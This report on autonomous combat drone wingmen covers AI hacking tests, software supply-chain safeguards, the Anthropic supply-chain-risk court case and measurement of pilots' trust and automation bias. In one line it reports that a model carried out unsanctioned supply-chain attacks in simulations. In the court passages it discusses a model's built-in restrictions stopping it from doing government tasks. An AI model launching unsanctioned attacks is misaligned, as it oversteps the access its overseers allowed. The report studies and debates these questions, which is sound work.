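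The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Public users of GPT-6.2 Astra face those safeguards, but an enemy state could avoid them by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that such models trailed the best ones in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that they might not match the latest jumps in ability.

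Zero Energy resembles a contractor's office network more than a wingman's flight computers, which run specialised software and spend much of their time cut off from other networks. The result is therefore most worrying for the places where vendors train, store and approve their software. Digital signatures let an aircraft reject an update that someone altered on the way, but they fail if an intruder controls the computer that signs it. A stronger safeguard is for the vendor and the government to build the software separately from the same source code and check that the two copies match. A match would show that neither build machine had inserted anything, though it would not expose a fault in the shared code or in the trained weights.

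Vendors' own coding tools may also need watching. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### When the supplier is the suspected risk

A legal dispute concerns whether a supplier's influence over its own model is a security risk even if nobody has broken in. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The same question arises for anyone who supplies a trained network to an air force, although the case isn't about aircraft software.

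The relevant law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone might sabotage a product, secretly take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority based its view on Anthropic's actions, regardless of the company's reasons for them.

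Anthropic disputes the facts and the reading of the law. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it says that it can't access a model, change it or switch it off once the model is running inside a secure government system, and that the government can test the model thoroughly beforehand. It says it offered contract language giving up any veto over operations. It also lists narrower remedies, including acceptance tests and limits on particular uses. The Pentagon maintained that Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

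Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at hostile actors who work by deception. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could make openly stated licence terms grounds for exclusion. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge called that designation unlawful retaliation.

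On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The Pentagon has a fair engineering point, whatever the courts decide about motive. A decision aid that declines a request in the middle of a battle has failed its user, even if the supplier meant well. A model that nobody can alter after delivery may still have restrictions from its training, and the buyer can't find them all by inspection.

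But the same is true of every supplier's trained models, so excluding one company doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's restrictions were at least partly written into a contract, so planners could take them into account, which they can't do with a hidden backdoor. Acceptance tests would catch many refusals, though probably not the rare ones. An air force that can't tolerate a refusal would also need a second supplier's software ready to take over, and would have to test the switch in advance.

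## How pilots come to trust the system, and how trust is measured

A pilot with calibrated trust avoids both overruling a good autonomous wingman, which wastes its abilities, and following a bad one, which can lose a fight. An air force that tries to get pilots to rely on the system more can easily teach them to rely on it too much.

### The price of rejecting good advice

Suppose a decision aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and a pilot working alone is right 75 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.) A sceptical pilot accepts 60 per cent of the good advice and 20 per cent of the bad. Over 100 decisions:

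- The aid gives good advice 90 times. The pilot accepts it 54 times and rejects it 36 times, but still gets 27 of those 36 decisions right.
- The aid gives bad advice 10 times. The pilot accepts it twice and rejects it eight times, and gets six of those eight decisions right.

The total is 54 + 27 + 6 = 87 right decisions, worse than the 90 the pilot would get by always following the aid. A more trusting pilot, who accepts 95 per cent of the good advice and 60 per cent of the bad, gets about 92 right. This pilot accepts three times as much bad advice but rejects far less good advice.

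The calculation assumes that after rejecting advice, the pilot is right 75 per cent of the time, whether the advice was good or bad. That figure may be too high for cases where the advice was bad, because problems the aid gets wrong may also be hard for a person. But the trusting pilot would still do better than someone who always follows the aid, as long as he got more than 28 per cent of those cases right.

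The aid's accuracy matters more. Suppose jamming cuts it to 60 per cent and the pilots don't change their habits:

| How the pilot uses the aid | Right decisions when the aid is 90% accurate | Right decisions when the aid is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows it | 90% | 60% |
| Sceptical | 87% | 78% |
| Trusting | 92% | 71% |
| Accepts only good advice | 98% | 90% |

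Under jamming, the trusting pilot would do better with the aid switched off. Neither pilot has calibrated trust, because neither changes habits when the conditions change. Testers therefore need to know how much good advice and how much bad advice a pilot accepts in each set of conditions.

### Gaze, heartbeat and taking over

Psychologists usually measure trust with questionnaires. DARPA's dogfighting programme, ACE, wanted to check the answers against what pilots did, and hired the Michigan company SoarTech to build a model of trust from several kinds of data. Each kind can mislead:

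| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or spoken rating | How much trust the pilot reports | One number may combine opinions about safety and tactics |
| Taking over from the AI | When the pilot rejects its flying | The pilot may be right to take over, or may just be exploring |
| Gaze | How often and how long the pilot checks on the AI | A pilot may look away because he is busy |
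| Performance on another task | How much attention the pilot can spare | Some pilots are simply better at the task |
| Heart rate, sweat and blood oxygen | Stress and mental workload | A dogfight is stressful whoever is flying |

*Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In* (Low, 2022) reproduces an account by Sue Halpern of The New Yorker, who watched two of the ACE trials at the University of Iowa in 2021. In the May trial, an Air National Guard pilot in a simulated cockpit played a simple battle-management game while an AI flew his own aircraft in a dogfight. In the game, his eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. An eye tracker recorded when he looked up to check on the AI, and he could stop the fight at any time by "paddling off". The researchers counted both as signs of distrust.

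The pilots didn't know that the researchers had set up some fights for them to win and others to put them in danger. This was a good design because pilots with calibrated trust should take over in the dangerous fights and rarely in the others. Katharine Woodruff, a researcher working with SoarTech, said that most pilots in the study trusted the AI when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from his aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology. Halpern's account gives no takeover rates.

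### The pilot who stopped an AI that was doing well

The pilot Halpern watched was another exception, because he paddled off even when his aircraft had a chance of reaching a good attacking position. He told Woodruff that he had seen the enemy starting to turn towards him, and that he wanted to "figure out my limits with the A.I." A graduate student who had helped design the experiment told the pilot he had "completely violated the construct of the experiment", because the AI was "performing fine", meaning it was not getting him killed. The student said they would need to push his behaviour in the opposite direction to make him a battle manager.

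The student's criticism seems a little unfair, because he knew how the researchers had set up the fights and the pilot didn't. The pilot also lost little by stopping early to learn about an unfamiliar system, since the computer could start another fight within moments. The same habit in a real battle would waste good positions. But if the researchers had persuaded this pilot to take over less often, they would also have needed to check that he still took over in the dangerous fights, to be sure they had calibrated his trust and not just increased it.

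In September a veteran pilot watched AI agents from three companies fight without a script. Woodruff asked him to rate his trust every minute or so, and he nearly always said it was high. Afterwards he complained that one agent had chased its opponent in circles with no prospect of a shot, when a real pilot would have run out of fuel or been caught from behind by someone else. His high ratings made sense if he meant that the AI wouldn't crash or get him shot down in the next minute, but they were a poor guide to what he thought of its tactics. Researchers should ask separately whether the pilot expects the aircraft to be safe, to do what he wants and to choose good tactics.

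### Measuring trust in the air

Tom Schnell, who runs the Iowa laboratory, told Halpern that "everyone's a hero in the sim". ACE therefore also put test pilots in an L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors to record their physical responses, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School funded a similar live-flight experiment, in which nine pilots did a mission-management task while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. Over nine scenarios, researchers gauged trust by measuring how often pilots disengaged the agent, how often they checked on it and how hard they were working. They could calculate these measures during the flight, and questionnaires supported them. But the researchers had not yet worked out whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too high or too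 low. SoarTech had the same problem in ACE, and Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes comparing pilots' trust with the AI's abilities as the next step.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots balance their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing other combat tasks. ACE partly funded the work. With the system, pilots in live combat manoeuvres did better on their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The agents only appeared to control the aircraft, so the result is mainly about attention. The increase in trust is desirable only if the autonomy deserved it, and a stronger test would include an agent that sometimes flew dangerously.

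PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator experiment in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots each monitored four CCAs in six scenarios. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable CCA. If each of those had only one, a pilot saw four faulty aircraft and 20 sound ones. Researchers can measure whether a pilot stops trusting only the faulty CCA or all four. Losing trust in all four would leave three reliable aircraft unused, though it would be sensible if all four shared the software that had failed.

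### Surprises, confidence and monthly updates

Early mistakes can do lasting damage to trust. In testing, the automatic ground collision avoidance system sometimes pulled up for no reason. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Halpern that test pilots stayed wary of it for years, even though it was saving lives.

Predictable behaviour helps pilots trust the drones, including pilots who aren't giving them orders. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, Cantwell (2026) reports from a panel of US Air Force officers that everyone in a large formation has to trust the drones to stay in their assigned airspace. But air forces pay for autonomy partly because it may find solutions nobody expected.

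During the first live flight of the autonomy software on a CCA, the software had to hold a height and speed inside a defined area. When it made an inappropriate turn, Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, nevertheless argues that operators should judge surprising behaviour on its merits instead of assuming a fault. He wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising autonomous agents that applies to every type of aircraft and gives the probability of failure for each kind of task.

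Two seconds is too short for a pilot to weigh the merits of a strange turn, so much of that reasoning would have to be in the manual already. Suppose one surprising turn in 20 is a mistake, and interrupting a good one does 2 points of harm. Close to an F-22, a mistaken turn might do 100 points of harm, so letting a surprising turn continue does an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. Interrupting does an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the pilot should step in. Far from any other aircraft, a mistake might do only 10 points of harm. Letting the turn continue then does an average of 0.5 points, less than the 1.9 from interrupting, so the pilot should leave the wingman alone. Search's intervention is consistent with this rule.

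Displays can make surprises less common by showing pilots what the AI is about to do. Phil Chu, a science adviser to ACE, said that a preview of the next four seconds would give pilots "a very long time". Four seconds is enough to stop a bad turn, but probably not to assess a plan of attack.

A display can also show the software's confidence in its recommendations. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an imperfect aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw its confidence change during the flight had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who knew only its overall reliability. The pilots in the worked example lacked this information when jamming began. Confidence figures help only if they are accurate. Engineers can check this by counting how many recommendations marked "80 per cent" turn out to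 be right, which should be about 80 in every 100. They should repeat the count under jamming, because a network can still report high confidence when it is wrong.

Frequent software updates can make a pilot's experience with a wingman out of date, and no display solves this. Cantwell reports that the Air Force wants trust to come from repetition, but also that Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the CCA experimental unit, hopes to criticise the software after one flight and have an improved version the next day. A pilot who had watched a wingman do something correctly 50 times would then be flying with a different version. The squadron should at least tell pilots which behaviours have changed and let them practise those in a simulator before flying.

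### When explanations increase over-reliance

Evidence is mixed on whether having an AI explain its advice helps people calibrate their trust in it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

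In the worked example, an explanation might raise the trusting pilot's acceptance of good advice from 95 to 98 per cent, and of bad advice from 60 to 90 per cent. His score would then fall from about 92 to about 90 per cent, no better than if he always followed the aid, though he would probably feel better informed.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch. A highlighted route through a hard maze does this, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

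The same test would make sense in a cockpit. "Hostile, because its radar signature matches a fighter" gives the pilot nothing new to check, while "Hostile on radar, but the infrared image doesn't match" points to a specific doubt. Edwards Air Force Base has described an emergency assistant on an iPad that searches checklists and manuals when a pilot notices something such as a warning light. If it also shows the passage it used, the pilot can check the advice by reading a few lines.

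Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An air force that chose its displays by pilots' preferences could therefore pick one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

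None of these three experiments used fighter pilots in combat, and a pilot under attack can't wait for a delayed recommendation. The methods seem better suited to a battle manager with several minutes to plan, or to the debrief. Jensen wants the autonomy to explain what it did and why in "pilot language", which Cantwell contrasts with the analysis engineers do after a flight. The explanation may be plausible but false, since a trained network doesn't store its reasons in words. Engineers can test it in simulation. If the explanation is that the wingman turned because of a radar warning, they can rerun the flight without the warning and see whether the wingman still turns.

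### Simulation first, or one wingman first

Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, says trust in CCAs starts with simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). He had once asked a crew developing CCA tactics why there wasn't more resistance, and a young fighter pilot replied that the drones were "going to save our lives". Kendall also said that in the simulations, pilots with CCAs are "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters.

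That result is a good reason for pilots to want CCAs, but not to trust a particular version of the software. The simulated drones may be more reliable than the real ones, and a pilot who has only won with them hasn't practised noticing when they fail. Simulators would be more useful for calibrating pilots' trust if instructors sometimes gave them a faulty wingman without warning. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, Sweeney (2025) makes the related proposal that engineers in squadrons should test how operators use AI as well as the AI itself, looking for bias and misuse.

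Gen. Mark Kelly, who led Air Combat Command, was more cautious. He said in 2023 that fighter pilots should learn to operate with one CCA before the Air Force asks them to control two or more (Tirpak, 2023, *ACC Boss*). The two views are compatible, because a pilot can practise with eight simulated wingmen and still begin with one real one, as the F-22 pilot did in October 2026. It is harder to know whether the Air Force will slow down if pilots find a second wingman too much to manage, because it has already ordered at least 150 aircraft.

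By 2026, pilots working on the programme were asking for less information. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said they first wanted to see everything and control "every minute thing", but as they became more comfortable their attitude changed to "Nah, I don't need to see that" (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). Cantwell adds that much of this confidence came from virtual practice, and that removing data reduced the pilots' workload.

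Pilots who remove numbers from the display may be showing calibrated trust or complacency. A pilot is right to remove numbers he has learned don't affect his decisions, but if he has never seen the wingman fail, he may remove the one he would need to notice a failure. The programme could find out which it is by comparing how quickly pilots notice a planted fault with the full display and with the reduced one.

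### How many wingmen can one pilot direct?

The Air Force hasn't made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Past proposals ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the service's acquisition office, said in December 2026 that the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming" and that more connected data could make it worse.

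Search says the answer depends on the job. He could land only one aircraft at a time with a joystick, but could potentially manage hundreds on patrol in fixed areas. Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a simple formula for this. If each robot needs attention for a time I, and can then work unattended for a time U, one person can manage at most

N = (U + I)/I

If each wingman needs 20 seconds of attention and can then work unattended for 100 seconds, an operator who does nothing else can manage six. An F-22 pilot who can spare only a quarter of his attention could manage 1.5, or one in practice. If better autonomy let each wingman work unattended for 300 seconds, the same pilot could manage four.

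Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes the wingmen take turns. In a fight, all four may meet the enemy together and ask to shoot at the same time. If the pilot needs 15 seconds for each request, he won't start on the fourth for 45 seconds. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, the wingman and its target would get about 23 kilometres closer in that time. Tests should therefore measure the longest delay in the busiest minute as well as the average workload. Search recommends that the proposed manual treat a task as riskier when the pilot has little time to give commands, which would help with the same problem.

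Software can also take over calculations from pilots. Sweeney gives the example of four fighters protecting an aircraft when their tanker moves unexpectedly. At least two must stay on guard, so someone has to recalculate when each pair should leave to refuel. The arithmetic isn't complex, but it takes a lot of attention from a pilot who is also flying, and a computer can do it quickly.

Another option is a second crew member. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a NATO-accredited air power centre, notes that images of a two-seat version of China's J-20 fighter have appeared. It says the reasons for the second seat are unclear, but that complex operations might justify a weapons officer. China has published no known measurements of how many drones such a crew can direct.

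### Whether approval is a real check

Suppose a wingman requests permission to fire when it is 10 kilometres from its last good firing position and closing on the target at 1,000 knots. The pilot has about 19 seconds to respond. If he needs 3 seconds to notice the request, 5 to read it and 20 to check the target against another sensor's data or with the battle manager, he is 9 seconds short. He can approve in time only by skipping the check that would have caught a mistake.

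More time to decide doesn't help if the operator has no independent information to check the system against. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile and that the operators had about a minute to decide. They also lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. According to Halpern, a later Pentagon report concluded that operators had given the Patriot too much autonomy.

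Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without the aid missed 3 per cent. Many students also followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine.

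When software makes fewer mistakes, people can become more likely to miss each one that remains. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A battle manager reviewing plans that are nearly always sound may likewise miss the rare bad one. This problem would be greater with the best DASH tool, which produced valid plans 97 per cent of the time, than with a poor one, although fewer bad plans would probably still get through overall with the better tool.

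An approval rate alone can't show whether a pilot is checking requests to shoot. Suppose one request in 50 is faulty, and a pilot approves 98 per cent of the good requests and 90 per cent of the faulty ones. Out of 500 requests, he would block one of the ten faulty ones and about ten of the 490 good ones. He would have read and answered every request, but his review would hardly have made the shooting safer.

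Testers can measure this by planting faulty requests in a simulator, such as a shot at an airliner or at a track that has just crossed another. They should give pilots 5, 15 and 60 seconds to answer, and find the time limit at which pilots can no longer tell good requests from bad ones. By the 3/n rule, a group of pilots who caught all of 60 independent planted errors could still be missing up to 5 per cent of such errors. Air Force Reserve Command says the Air Force's operational testers already observe exercises run by ordinary CCA crews. The testers could collect similar data there with simulated shots.

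If pilots need 30 seconds to make a real check, the wingman should request approval at least 30 seconds before it has to fire, and an unanswered request should lapse. The wingman will sometimes miss a good shot as a result. Human approval makes little sense for urgent actions such as dodging a missile. Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, compares it to asking a driver's permission before inflating an air bag. But although a wingman can usually return to its task after dodging a missile that isn't there, it can't undo shooting down an airliner.
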